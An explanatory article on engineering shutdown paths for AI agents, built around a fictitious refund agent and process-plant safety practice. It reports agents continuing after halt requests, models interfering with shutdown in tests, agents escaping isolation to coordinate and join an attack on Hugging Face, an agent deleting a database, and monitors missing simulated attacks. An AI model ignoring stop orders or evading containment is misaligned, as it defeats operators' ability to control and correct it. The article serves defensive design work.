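# Engineering dependable shutdown paths for AI agents in business systems

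## What does it take to shut down an AI agent in a business system?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model proposes. Companies use agents to answer customers, change database records, deploy code and move money. Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, connected its agents to the payment company Stripe so they could issue refunds, according to Stripe's *Decagon AI decreases costs for customer support operations by 65%*. When such an agent goes wrong, someone has to take away its access, and the refunds must actually have stopped by the time that person believes they have.

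The software industry calls a mechanism for shutting down an AI agent a kill switch. TechTarget, a trade publication, uses the term for anything that halts, isolates or disables an agent, from a brief pause to a hard stop. One of its examples is a support agent that issues refunds that violate policy. Kill switches have no common design standard, but process plants, where a late or failed shutdown can cause a fire, have standards for their shutdown equipment and a discipline called functional safety for designing, testing and maintaining it. How much of that discipline applies to AI agents depends on how an agent's actions reach the outside world.

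### A refund agent

From here on, the example is a fictitious online shop with invented numbers. The shop runs a refund agent. An orchestrator (an agent that divides up a task) reads customers' complaints and distributes them among 8 subagents (agents that each handle a part). Each subagent can make up to 5 payment calls a second, for a total of up to 40. Each also has an access token, a time-limited digital credential that a system accepts as proof of permission. Tokens last 15 minutes. The shop can revoke a permission, which means withdrawing it before it expires, and the revocation message takes 2 seconds to arrive. One afternoon the shop edits its returns policy, and the agent misreads the new wording and starts issuing refunds for goods that customers haven't sent back.

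Two seconds is a plausible delay. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for containing faults among agents on several computers and reports how long its control commands took to be confirmed. In pilot runs, 99 in 100 confirmations came back within about a third of a second at every site. In the main runs, that time rose to 2.3 seconds at the busiest site, where commands had to queue. A stop order tends to go out when the system is busy, so the slower figure is the one to plan with.

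### One refund, from proposal to payment

A refund begins when the model in one subagent writes a reply containing a tool call, which is a request to act on an outside system. The program around the model, called the harness, prompts the model, runs any tool calls in the reply and feeds the results back, repeating this cycle until the task is finished. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, treats the model as untrusted, so its reply is "a request, not a decision". The harness can check the call against its rules, or ask a person, before running it.

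The harness then passes the call to a tool server, a program that stands in front of the payment system. Many companies use the Model Context Protocol for this step, and its maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, defines a message that names a tool and its arguments, and requires the server to validate the inputs and apply its own access controls.

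The next step is the credential check. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the harness's client to attach the access token to every web request, and the server to confirm that the token is valid and was issued for that server. The server refuses expired or invalid tokens. But the protocol makes authorization optional, and a server that runs as a local program takes its credentials from its environment instead, so a company cannot assume this check happens. The server also must not forward the agent's token to anyone else. It needs a separate credential for the payment company, and that credential keeps working after the agent's token stops working.

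The call now reaches the payment company. The commit point is the moment when the shop can no longer simply withdraw the refund. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places it where the tool can no longer revoke the action on its own, for instance when it has handed an e-mail over for delivery. How late this happens depends on the business system. Under Stripe's *Cancel a refund*, software can cancel a refund only while it is waiting for the customer to do something, which happens with only some payment methods. For card refunds, Stripe's *Canceling a refund* allows "a very short window", and only a person using the company's web dashboard can cancel. A clerk might catch one or two refunds that way, but at 40 refunds a second, the commit point of a card refund is in practice the moment the payment company accepts the request.

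### What outlives the agent's process

An operator who notices the wrong refunds will probably start by ending the agent's program. That stops the model, but work already under way can continue without it. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in a harness, which immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion". The command kept running, and the program exited only after the command had finished its effect on the outside world. The same thing happened in all three runs. In another test, a command with a 3-second limit finished its work after the harness had reported a timeout. Effects like these, which occur after the operator has heard that the agent stopped, are called late effects. Joshi's evidence comes from one mode of one harness, tested by its builder, so it shows that the fault occurs but not how common it is.

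The access token also exists outside the program. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the internet standard on the subject, describes two designs. In one, the token is only a reference, and the server checks it with the issuer at every use, so a revocation takes effect at the next call. In the other, the token is self-contained and the server accepts it without checking with the issuer, so a revocation has no effect until the server receives a separate message or the token expires.

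Short token lifetimes limit the damage, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends them to reduce what a thief can do with a leaked token. But clients often renew short-lived tokens with a refresh token, a second credential used only to get new access tokens. The standard allows an issuer that revokes an access token to revoke the matching refresh token too, but doesn't require it. If the shop revoked only a subagent's 15-minute access token, the subagent could use its refresh token to get a new one and keep working.

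Queued and scheduled work can continue after an operator stops the agent. If the shop's payment server keeps refunds in a queue, the queued requests have already passed the credential check, and the server will send them on with its own key. Schedules can also restart the agent. Joshi lists them among the triggers that start an agent's work when nobody is there, so a nightly job could restart in the evening what an operator killed in the afternoon. Cutting the connection doesn't solve this, because the Model Context Protocol has had no sessions since its July 2026 version. Each request stands alone, and any copy of the server can take it. An extension of the protocol handles long-running tasks, and a server that keeps state between calls stores it under a handle, a name that outlives any single connection.

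Subagents may run in other processes or on other machines, with their own tokens. Some of the harm may also come from work that has not started. Zhan and colleagues let one agent's faulty output spread to other agents, then examined the harmful effects that were still preventable when the alarm fired. Of 76 such effects, the agents had already issued the call for only one. The other 75 would have come from later work, so emptying the queue of issued calls would have prevented at most one.

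Zhan and colleagues describe a similar but much larger incident from July 2026. During cybersecurity evaluations inside OpenAI, agents that were meant to work in isolation used shared credentials for a software repository to build a message board. Halting the experiments and wiping the repository did not end the coordination. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

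### How a process plant trips

Engineers in the process industries have long faced a similar problem, because switching off a plant's controller does not lower the pressure in a tank. So they build a second system, called a safety-instrumented system, to detect hazardous events and bring the plant to a safe state or keep it there.

*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides such a system into three parts. Sensors, which can include a push-button, detect the condition. Logic compares the signal with a preset limit. Final elements, such as valves and circuit breakers, cut off the process. In one example, a dedicated transmitter reports the pressure in a tank. The "high" limit sets off an alarm, and the "high high" limit sets off a trip, which means the shutdown is activated. When the pressure passes the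 "high high" limit, the logic sends a signal, often just "off", to a small electrically operated valve, which changes position and makes the large shutdown valve close.

A demand is an event that requires the system to respond. Demands on such systems are usually rare, and the standards define low-demand operation as an average of no more than one a year. Faults can stay hidden between demands, because a valve that has seized open looks just like a healthy valve that happens to be open. A fault that would prevent shutdown is a dangerous failure, and it is a dangerous undetected failure as long as nobody notices it. The opposite error is a spurious trip, a shutdown when nothing was wrong. Reducing the risk of one error can increase the risk of the other. For example, a valve that closes whenever it loses power protects the plant better but also stops production more often. A spurious trip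 can also cause harm, as in Lundteigen's example of an airbag that goes off while the car is on the road.

A process is in a safe state when it does no further harm, even if its work is unfinished. How it gets there depends on the process, since an oil platform generally has to shut down, while an aircraft has to fly on to an airport.

The safety system is separate from the normal control system. Lundteigen's rule is that a fault in another system should not prevent the safety system from doing its job. In practice, this means using separate sensors, logic and, as far as possible, valves. A process shutdown system usually sends a command to the normal control system too, but engineers do not count that command as part of the safety function. Some industries cannot separate the two systems. In railway signalling, any failure of normal operation can be immediately unsafe, so the control system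 itself has to meet the safety requirements.

### The same parts around an agent

In the refund shop, the agent corresponds to the plant's normal control system, and the process to protect is the movement of the shop's money.

| Term | Pressure trip | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled process | Tank and contents | Refunds from the shop's account |
| Normal control | Pressure controller | Orchestrator, 8 subagents and their harnesses |
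| Sensor | Pressure transmitter, push-button | Count of refunds with no matching return, stop button |
| Logic | Compares pressure with the limit | Separate service that compares the count with a limit and issues the stop order |
| Final element | Shutdown valve | Gate in front of the payment system that refuses refund calls |
| Demand | Pressure above the limit | Refunds for goods nobody has sent back |
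| Safe state | Valve shut, flow stopped | No further refund reaches its commit point, open cases wait |
| Dangerous failure | Valve seized open | Gate still accepts a revoked token |
| Spurious trip | Faulty transmitter closes the valve | Honest rush of returns after a holiday trips the gate |

Placing the agent in the row for normal control limits what it should be allowed to do. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026) argues that the controller should never be the final layer of protection, and that an AI system that optimizes a process should have no power to change trip settings, suppress safety functions or alter shutdown logic. Koelemij is writing about refineries and reactors, and draws on more than 45 years in process automation rather than on measurements. The argument also applies to office work, because if a subagent has misread the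 returns policy, it will rely on the same misreading when it judges whether the refunds look right.

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) also covers this arrangement, in which non-AI safety functions guard equipment controlled by AI. The report is mainly about preventing injury, along with damage to property and the environment, and it treats preventing serious economic loss as a further benefit. A runaway refund agent, which causes financial loss, is therefore a marginal case for functional safety.

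The gate has become somewhat easier to build. In the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, each request over the web names the tool in a header, the part of a message that intermediaries read first. A gateway can therefore refuse every refund call without reading the rest of the message.

### Where the comparison is weak

Software faults come from how people designed the software and what they changed afterwards, not from physical deterioration, as when a valve corrodes and sticks. ISO/IEC call the resulting failures systematic because they follow deterministically from a cause, and people can eliminate them only by changing the design, the procedures or whatever else produced them. Safety engineers concentrated on random breakdowns when safety functions consisted of hardware alone, and shifted their attention to design faults as software took over.

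For the shop, this means that a gate with a mistake in its token check will make that mistake every time, on every copy, from the day it is deployed. A good record also counts for less with a gate than with a valve. Ten years of data on a type of valve help an engineer predict how it will perform in the eleventh, but the gate's record applies only until someone changes the gate or anything it depends on. If the gate blocks calls by name and the shop's developers rename the refund tool, the gate no longer blocks refund calls, although no component has broken. Failure probabilities from industrial plants therefore need care when applied to software.

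The other problem is that an agent's actions can take routes nobody has mapped, whereas a tank has a limited number of pipes, all of them on a drawing. The refund agent might send money through the payment tool, but it might also write a row to the orders database that a nightly job turns into a payment, e-mail a customer a credit code, or ask someone in finance to make the transfer. A gate that can refuse actions protects the shop fully only if every action with an effect passes through it, a condition called complete mediation. Khan built such a gate and makes every claim for it conditional on complete mediation. Khan lists shared files, shared memory and direct communication between programs on one machine among the channels that a gate on network traffic will miss. Zhan and colleagues also assume complete mediation, but only for actions that someone has registered with their system, so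 their guarantee doesn't cover unregistered actions.

When a call is refused, agent software may try another way to complete it as part of its ordinary work. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself and retry with different arguments. The protocol's authorization rules also say that a client acting for a user should respond to a refusal for insufficient permission by requesting a token with more permission. Both rules are sensible in normal operation, but during a shutdown they can lead to another attempt after a refusal. A gate therefore has to block repeated and altered calls, and the token issuer has to be notified of the stop as well.

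### Requirements for a shutdown path

The shutdown path is everything that must work to end the agent's effects once a problem is detected. It has to act without the agent's help. Norwegian offshore regulations, which Lundteigen quotes, require more than separating shutdown from normal control. Operators in the control room must also be able to bring the facility to a safe condition by hand, without relying on the programmable parts of the emergency shutdown system. The shop needs at least a stop that works while the orchestrator hangs, retries or reports that everything is normal.

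The shutdown also has to finish within a known stopping time, measured from the stop order until no further effect can take place. Lundteigen includes response time among the performance requirements for individual safety functions, because a correct action that comes too late gives no protection. The shop's 2-second revocation message is only part of the stopping time, because calls that have already passed the gate when the message arrives still have to finish or fail.

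The shutdown path must cover every route through which the agent can have an effect. In the shop, this includes the tokens and refresh tokens of all 8 subagents, the payment server's own key, the queue, the nightly schedule, and the database row that becomes a payment. Somebody has to write this list and update it whenever the agent gets a new tool.

Finally, the company must be able to show that the shutdown path works. Lundteigen notes that many dangerous faults stay hidden in normal operation, which is why plants test at regular intervals. For agents, TechTarget recommends shutdown drills that measure the response time and verify that the credentials no longer work. In the refund shop, the tester would try the old tokens on the payment server after the stop, then check the payment company's records for late refunds, because the agent's own log may already list them as aborted.

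## Can an agent be asked to stop, and where should the stop act if not?

The simplest way to stop an agent is to send it a message asking it to stop. Agents already read text as part of their work, so the refund shop could send this message to all 8 subagents without installing anything new. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measures how often agents comply with two kinds of request from a server: not to start, and to break off a task already under way.

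### Asking an agent not to start

Munirathinam's Recuse Signal is a request written as a line of text in a fixed format, with a short notice in plain English below it. A server can send it through its existing channels. The experiments used SSH, the standard way of logging in to a remote machine, and put the signal in the banner shown on each new connection. Munirathinam compares it to robots.txt, the file websites use to ask crawlers not to visit certain pages. Neither blocks access, so a program with valid credentials that ignores the signal can still log in as usual.

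In the main test, five models were given the harmless task of checking how full a server's disk was. Each model made 20 attempts with a notice telling it to stay out. Their credentials worked, so the notice was the only obstacle. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew every time, GPT-4o withdrew 15 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 times. Llama-3.3-70B mostly produced garbled output and never connected. It registered the notice in only 3 attempts and withdrew in none of them. Without the notice, the models completed the task in 98 of 100 runs, so the notice caused the withdrawals.

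A milder notice to slow down had no measurable effect on how many commands agents ran. When agents were instead asked to acknowledge the notice and carry on, none mentioned it to the operator in 100 runs.

One result from a smaller experiment matters more for shutdown than these percentages. When the system prompt stated that the server's owner had authorized the disk check, GPT-4o went ahead in 4 of 5 runs. Munirathinam considers this arguably correct, since an owner may overrule a notice. In the refund shop, though, the orchestrator writes the subagents' instructions, and if it has misread the returns policy, it could well tell them that the shop has approved the refunds.

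Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, declined the task in all four of its runs and reported the notice, but the disk command had already run each time because the login returned the banner and the command's output together. Munirathinam counts these runs as withdrawals, which is reasonable in a study of what agents decide to do, but if the command had issued a refund, the money would have been sent before the agent declined.

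### Asking a running agent to stop

In the mid-task stopping test, the agents had to check a server's disk, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After the first or second command, they received a halt notice telling them to issue no further commands and return control to the operator. Under the signal's published rules, an unfinished task doesn't justify continuing. The notice came at the end of a command's output, where a real server could put it, in half of the 40 runs, and as a message in the conversation in the other half.

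None of the 40 runs stopped when asked. The two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the task. The channel affected only whether they mentioned the request, which they always did when it came as a message and never did when it came in the command output. Even when it came as a message, they tended to mention it only after finishing the job and writing the summary.

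Munirathinam repeated the test on the same equipment with the halt request placed in the command output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. Yet GPT-4o-mini had always obeyed the request not to start, while Gemini had obeyed it only about half the time. A company therefore can't assume that a model that obeys a request at login will also stop when told to later.

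These are small samples of short, read-only tasks on one server. With 20 runs, Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Munirathinam also points out that an agent that completes two harmless checks and then reports the halt may be winding down rather than ignoring it. The difference hardly matters for refunds, because if each of the 8 subagents made two more payment calls while winding down, 16 more customers would get money they weren't owed.

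The models tested are older, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. A company that wanted to rely on requests would have to test its own model, and retest after every model change. Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, so the shutdown path must not rely on the agent's cooperation.

### Enforcing the stop in the agent's software

Munirathinam then moved the decision to stop from the model to an interceptor, a small piece of code in the harness. It scanned every tool result for the halt line and, when it found one, ended the agent's loop before the model could take another turn. On a simulated task with six models, the interceptor stopped all 120 runs that contained a halt, with no tool calls afterward, and did not stop any of the 60 runs without one. When the same models received the halt only as a request, 28 of 120 runs (23%) stopped, and Gemini accounted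 for 20 of those 28. The agents took 195 more actions after the requests.

As Munirathinam says, the perfect score follows from the design, because the interceptor cannot let the loop continue once the halt line arrives. The experiment therefore confirms that the code worked with six real models, including when a model put several tool calls in one reply. It doesn't show what happens to a call already sent from the harness, because the tools were simulated and had no outside effects.

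The interceptor acts only when a tool result comes back, so it can't interrupt a slow call, and it has no effect on an agent running outside the loop it monitors. It also reacts to the halt line no matter who wrote it. If the shop's subagents fetched complaints through a tool, a customer could stop them by pasting the line into a complaint (a spurious trip). Sending the stop order to the harness through a separate, authenticated channel would avoid that problem.

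### Seven places to act

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, says, "Stopping execution and revoking authority are separate operations." It advises companies to be able to do both. Each place where a stop can act handles only part of the shutdown.

| Where the stop acts | What it cuts off | What keeps running | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
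| Agent software (the harness) | The agent's next step | Calls already sent, agents in other harnesses | A harness the company controls, a stop order that reaches it |
| Operating-system process | The program and its future work | Calls already sent, separate tool servers, copies on other machines | A list of every machine, a block on restarting |
| Model gateway | New replies from the model | Calls in replies already received, queues, scheduled jobs | All model traffic passing through the gateway |
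| Tool gateway | New calls to the tools behind it | The agent itself, calls already let through | Complete mediation |
| Credential issuer | New tokens, and old ones if someone revokes them | Work that has passed the credential check, the payment server's own key | Systems that check with the issuer or act on its revocation messages |
| Network | Traffic between chosen addresses | Local work, requests already delivered | Knowing the addresses, no other route |
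| Business system | New effects of the blocked kind in that system | The agent's work elsewhere, refunds already accepted | A check just before the commit point |

### Stopping the agent

A model gateway is a server between a company's agents and the models they use. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike released an "AI Kill Switch" that works at the gateway. According to CrowdStrike's product page, *Falcon Guardian*, the switch cuts off access to designated models and providers, and blocking by type of agent is "coming soon". Until then, a shop that used the switch to block its refund agent's model would probably also cut off every other agent that reaches that model through the gateway.

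CrowdStrike's press release, quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), promised broader controls that let a defender terminate an agent where it runs, keep it from launching again and cut off its network access. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported, however, that only the control over model access was live at launch. CrowdStrike said that termination on the machine would follow soon, without giving a date, and that it was still developing controls for cloud environments, identities, business applications and browsers.

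The missing parts matter because a refund doesn't need the model again once the model has proposed it. Suppose a subagent's model replies with three refund calls. The harness holds the reply in memory and sends the calls one after another to the payment server, which forwards them to the payment company using the server's own credential. If an operator closes the model gateway after the first call, the harness can still send the other two because they don't pass through the gateway. The harness gets an error only when it next sends a request to the model. Queued refunds and the nightly job's payments also still go out.

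Some harnesses might also switch to a second model provider when the first one fails. That's sensible in an ordinary outage, but if traffic to the second provider bypasses the gateway, the agent keeps running.

Still, closing the model gateway prevents new decisions, because all 8 subagents need the model. The operator can do this without knowing which tools the subagents have. It is useful when most of the harm would come from work that hasn't started, as in the fault that Zhan and colleagues studied.

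Ending the agent's process also prevents new decisions, as long as nothing restarts it. CrowdStrike offers a control that defines which agents may run on a company's managed machines, which could block a restart. But the operator has to find every copy of the agent, and agent frameworks can leave work running after they report a stop. If an outside provider hosts the agent, the shop has no process of its own to end. According to OpenAI's guide, the provider then operates the harness, so the shop would need a stop control from the provider and evidence that it works.

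On ServiceNow, a platform for running companies' internal workflows and agents, "kill switch" refers to several different things. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a control over triggers, the rules that start an agent when an event occurs. If a trigger fires too often, ServiceNow sends warning e-mails, and in the control's strictest mode it disables the trigger on the third consecutive day of excess. This limits waste and cost, but it would be useless as an emergency stop for a refund agent that can make 40 payment calls a second.

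An article on ServiceNow Community, the company's user forum, describes a more immediate, two-step procedure. An administrator cancels the agent's running jobs in the table where the platform records them, then deactivates the trigger so that the agent doesn't start again. An administrator who only cancels the jobs may have to do so again when the next event arrives. ServiceNow has since added a feature for deactivating agents, called AI Agent Containment, to its central control product, AI Control Tower.

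### Taking away the agent's access

Okta is a credential issuer whose software manages sign-ins and issues access tokens. Its kill switch for AI agents is a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server, which issues the tokens. According to Okta's support site, the agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. If the shop's operator took only these three steps, the subagents could keep issuing refunds for up to 15 minutes.

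In a press release, Okta uses the name "kill switch" for a different function, Universal Logout for AI Agents, and promises that it can "instantly revoke all access tokens". Universal Logout withdraws tokens already issued, while the three-step procedure stops new ones from being issued. The shop needs both, but an operator who has read only the press release might take the three-step procedure for a complete stop.

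Universal Logout also has limited reach. Okta's *Introducing Universal Logout for all Adaptive MFA customers* (2025) describes the general version as a way to revoke sessions and tokens across federated applications, which rely on Okta for sign-in. Those tokens don't include the payment server's own key, and a server that accepts self-contained tokens still has to receive the revocation message.

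At a conference in May 2026, ServiceNow's product chief, Amit Zavery, demonstrated a stop that begins with permissions. He used AI Control Tower on a simulated agent that had received a hidden instruction to set shipping prices to $1. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company’s AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, reports that one button revoked the agent's permissions, traced its actions across the systems it had touched and opened a security incident. The trace helps whoever has to repair what the agent changed. But the demonstration included no published measurement of how long the revocation took or what happened to calls in progress, and the refund shop would need to know both. The product tracks permissions with software from Veza, a company ServiceNow bought. Techzine's *ServiceNow moves beyond control tower to govern and kill enterprise AI* describes an identity token attached to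 every agent, action and permission. If an agent got a credential outside that system, the software would presumably not track it.

A tool gateway can refuse a call even when the agent's token is still valid. It can also be more selective, blocking refunds while letting the agent look up orders. OpenAI's guide recommends that companies keep an emergency way to disable a single risky capability and revoke the narrowest authority that will contain the problem, so that useful work can continue. But a narrow block leaves the agent running, so it depends even more on complete mediation.

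*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an overview for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that network blocks can range from one address to the connections among many. A network block needs no help from the agent, but its effect depends on where it is placed. If the shop cuts the link between the agent's machines and the payment server, the refunds already in the queue still go out. If it cuts the link between the payment server and the payment company, the queue stops too, but so do refunds that clerks have approved, and perhaps the shop's sales if they use the same connection. A refund request in transit at the moment of the cut may also have reached the payment company even though the confirmation never came back, so the shop would have to check the payment company's records to find out what had happened.

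### Stopping at the business system

OpenAI's guide advises companies to put controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and gives payment thresholds as an example. In the refund shop, the best place for the stop is inside the payment server, after the queue and just before the server sends a refund to the payment company. A block there stops refunds from all 8 subagents, whichever machine they run on and whatever tokens they hold. It also stops refunds already in the queue, as well as the nightly job's payments if that job pays through the same server.

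A limit at this point can help before anyone gives a stop order. The guide defines "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. If the payment server holds every refund above a certain total until a clerk approves it, that total caps the loss even if nobody has noticed the problem.

But the payment server can't stop the agent from e-mailing a credit code, so each system in which the agent can do harm needs its own block. The server also has to distinguish the agent's refunds from the clerks'. If they share an account, the shop can't block the agent's refunds without blocking the clerks' too. The guide recommends giving agents identities separate from those of the staff, and being able to block only the agent is a good reason to do so.

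Even a block inside the target system can have gaps. Besides the SSH banner, Munirathinam built a version of the Recuse Signal for Kubernetes, a system that companies use to run software across many machines. In its blocking mode, it refused a test account's attempt to start new software on a live installation. It checks changes and connections, but not requests that only read data. Administrator accounts are exempt, so it wouldn't stop an agent with administrator rights. If the checking service fails, Kubernetes lets requests through. Munirathinam chose that setting so that a faulty checker couldn't paralyze the installation, which is reasonable for a notice that relies on cooperation. In a shutdown gate, the same setting would make an unnoticed outage of the checker a dangerous undetected failure.

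### Can one switch contain an incident?

Several critics think kill switches are oversold. In *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) declares the kill switch dead but containment still possible. Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik, quoted by Slashdot, is more measured and calls a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button." It may prevent further actions, but it won't necessarily reverse messages already sent or transactions already initiated. Kaushik adds that its value depends on how fast someone detects the problem, which environments the switch covers, and whether the agent or the security infrastructure has been compromised.

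At ServiceNow's conference, chief executive Bill McDermott described an AI agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. He used the story to sell a product with a stop button, but it's hard to see how a person could have noticed the deletion, understood it and pressed a button in that time. Limits on what the agent was allowed to delete would have been more useful.

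Feldgoise and colleagues also point out that incidents differ in where they can be stopped. Restricting access to a model may be enough against one malicious user, whereas an agent that has escaped from a contained environment may require several broad measures at once, with more disruption to everyone else. Whoever orders the shutdown has to find out where the incident comes from, which mechanism would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. In the refund shop, one team might run the payment server, another the sign-in system and a third the model gateway. Up to 40 refunds go out every second, so the shop has to settle these questions in advance and connect the stop order to all the mechanisms it needs.

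Acting at several points at once answers part of the objection. In the shop, a single stop order could block refunds at the payment server, revoke the subagents' tokens and refresh tokens, and halt the orchestrator and subagents. Each measure covers gaps in the others. If a token revocation arrives late, the payment server still refuses the refund. If a subagent tries to e-mail credit codes instead of issuing refunds, the e-mail system rejects its revoked token. If the developers forgot to list one of the agent's tools, halting the agent still prevents new calls to that tool. This protection is weaker if the measures share a sign-in system, a network or a control panel, because one fault could then disable them all.

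Adding more layers doesn't recover money already paid out or help anyone notice the wrong refunds sooner. OpenAI's guide treats recovery, which includes repairing whatever the agent changed, as a separate stage after stopping and containing the incident. For the shop, that would mean comparing the payment company's records with the returns that arrived and asking some customers to repay their refunds.

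## Who or what should give the stop order?

To stop the shop's refund agent, a person or a program has to detect that refunds are going wrong, decide that the problem is bad enough to stop them, and carry out the stop. These are separate jobs, and any one of them can fail while the others work. A dashboard may show thousands of wrong refunds to a clerk who has no authority to act, or the gate may work but nobody gives the order to use it.

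Programs are the obvious choice for counting refunds and closing the gate. It is harder to settle who should decide whether to close it, a person or a program.

### An alert, then a trip

Process plants use both human operators and automatic trips. In Lundteigen's pressure tank, an operator can use the time between the alarm limit and the higher trip limit to find out why the pressure is rising and perhaps correct it. If the operator is slow or wrong and the pressure reaches the trip limit, the valve closes automatically.

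The shop could do the same with refunds that have no matching return. Suppose it alerts a supervisor at 20 such refunds in a day and stops the agent automatically at 200. If the agent issues 40 refunds a second, its full speed, and gets every one wrong, the alert comes after half a second and the automatic stop after five seconds. The supervisor has four and a half seconds to respond, hardly enough time to open the dashboard.

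The time available is the gap between the two limits divided by the speed of the process. Here that is 180 refunds at 40 a second, or 4.5 seconds. To give the supervisor a full minute, the shop would have to raise the trip limit to 2,420 and accept that many wrong refunds. A better option is to slow the agent down at the alert. If the payment server then lets through only one of the agent's refunds a second, the remaining 180 take three minutes, which gives the supervisor time to look but makes customers wait a little longer.

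Plants also distinguish between small and large shutdowns. In Lundteigen's account, the process shutdown system automatically closes the valves around a single unit. The emergency shutdown system can cut the main power to the whole facility. Operators trigger it by hand for a few severe process events, using a screen, a separate panel or push-buttons around the plant, and confirmed fire or gas can trigger it automatically. Offshore, the emergency system has several levels, and each level also activates the ones below it.

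For the shop, this suggests an automatic trip that blocks only the agent's refunds. A person would decide whether to shut down all of customer service or cut the link to the payment company, which would also stop legitimate transactions. Some products already let operators choose how much to stop. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator using a tool from Salesforce's MuleSoft can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.

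### Choosing what to count

An automatic shutdown is only as reliable as the metric that triggers it. Each of the obvious metrics misses some faults and causes some needless shutdowns.

| Measure | Would catch | Would miss | Could trip needlessly when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds with no matching return | The misread returns policy | Refunds that are too large for goods that did come back | The warehouse is late recording returns |
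| Total refunded in a day | Refunds that are too many or too large | Small wrong refunds spread over months | Customers return gifts after a holiday |
| Refund calls per second | Extra copies of the agent that nobody knew about | Wrong refunds at normal speed | The agent clears a backlog after an outage |
| Refused or failed calls | An agent that keeps retrying after a refusal | Any wrong refund that the payment company accepts | The payment company has an outage |

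The last two measures would help little against the fault in the example. The 8 subagents can't exceed 40 calls a second, so a limit above 40 would never stop them, and a limit much below 40 would stop them on any busy afternoon. The error count would stay at zero because every wrong refund goes through successfully.

Comparing refunds with returns works better because it checks the agent's output against a record that somebody else keeps. This check fails if the agent gets permission to mark goods as received, because a subagent closing its open cases might then erase the mismatch that the counter is meant to detect. The counter should also include queued refunds so that it can detect a problem before the money is paid out.

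An agent can do harm while acting at a normal rate, for example by giving customers bad advice or probing systems it has no business with. AI companies therefore use other AI models to watch for suspicious behavior, with mixed results so far. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Of these, 20 were never caught, and only 8 were caught every time. Because the attacks were designed to test the monitor, the results are weak evidence of how well it catches ordinary mistakes. A company that uses such a monitor still needs hard limits for when it misses something.

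### One minute to decide

The best argument for letting a person decide is that they may know facts the counter doesn't track. Suppose the shop recalls a dangerous kettle and tells customers to throw it away and claim their money back. Those refunds will all be correct, even though none will have a matching return. An automatic trip would block them, while a supervisor who knew about the recall would let them continue. A person can also choose a narrower stop than the preset one. And if automatic trips keep interrupting legitimate work, somebody will eventually raise the limits until they no longer protect anything.

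But if the supervisor gets the alert at 20 wrong refunds and takes one minute to decide, the agent can make another 2,400 payment calls before the stop order goes out. One minute is also optimistic, because the supervisor has to be at work, see the alert, understand it, have the authority to stop the agent and be willing to answer for the lost business if the alarm is false. The automatic trip sends its order at 200 refunds, at any hour, without depending on anyone's willingness to risk a false alarm.

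A needless trip also does less harm than a late one. It makes customers wait for their refunds until somebody looks into it, whereas a late trip lets the agent pay out money that the shop may never recover. The automatic trip is therefore the better choice for this agent. Whoever announces the kettle recall can exempt that product from the count in advance, which is easier than having a person decide on every stop. The balance would be different for an agent whose interruption is itself harmful, such as one that keeps a hospital's computers running.

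Axios describes a compromise that OpenAI has adopted. When an AI monitor flags an agent that seems to be doing something dangerous, it alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A person still decides, but must stop the agent if still unsure when the time runs out. The time limit suits slow incidents such as the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before its models got in. In the refund shop, an agent running at full speed would issue 72,000 refunds in 30 minutes. The limit there would have to be seconds, which would make the rule an automatic stop that staff could briefly cancel. OpenAI aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

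People are better placed to decide whether to restart. Nothing gets worse while the supervisor reads the complaints and the returns policy, so there is time to use context that the counter lacked. The gate should therefore stay shut until a person reopens it, even if the count falls back below the limit at midnight.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Share trading had this problem long before AI agents. On August 1, 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market over about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the market regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to a software installation mistake.

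Knight's program for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges ran on eight servers. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched the old code on. That code used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so on August 1 the eighth server kept sending orders. The 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, on average about 1,500 a second.

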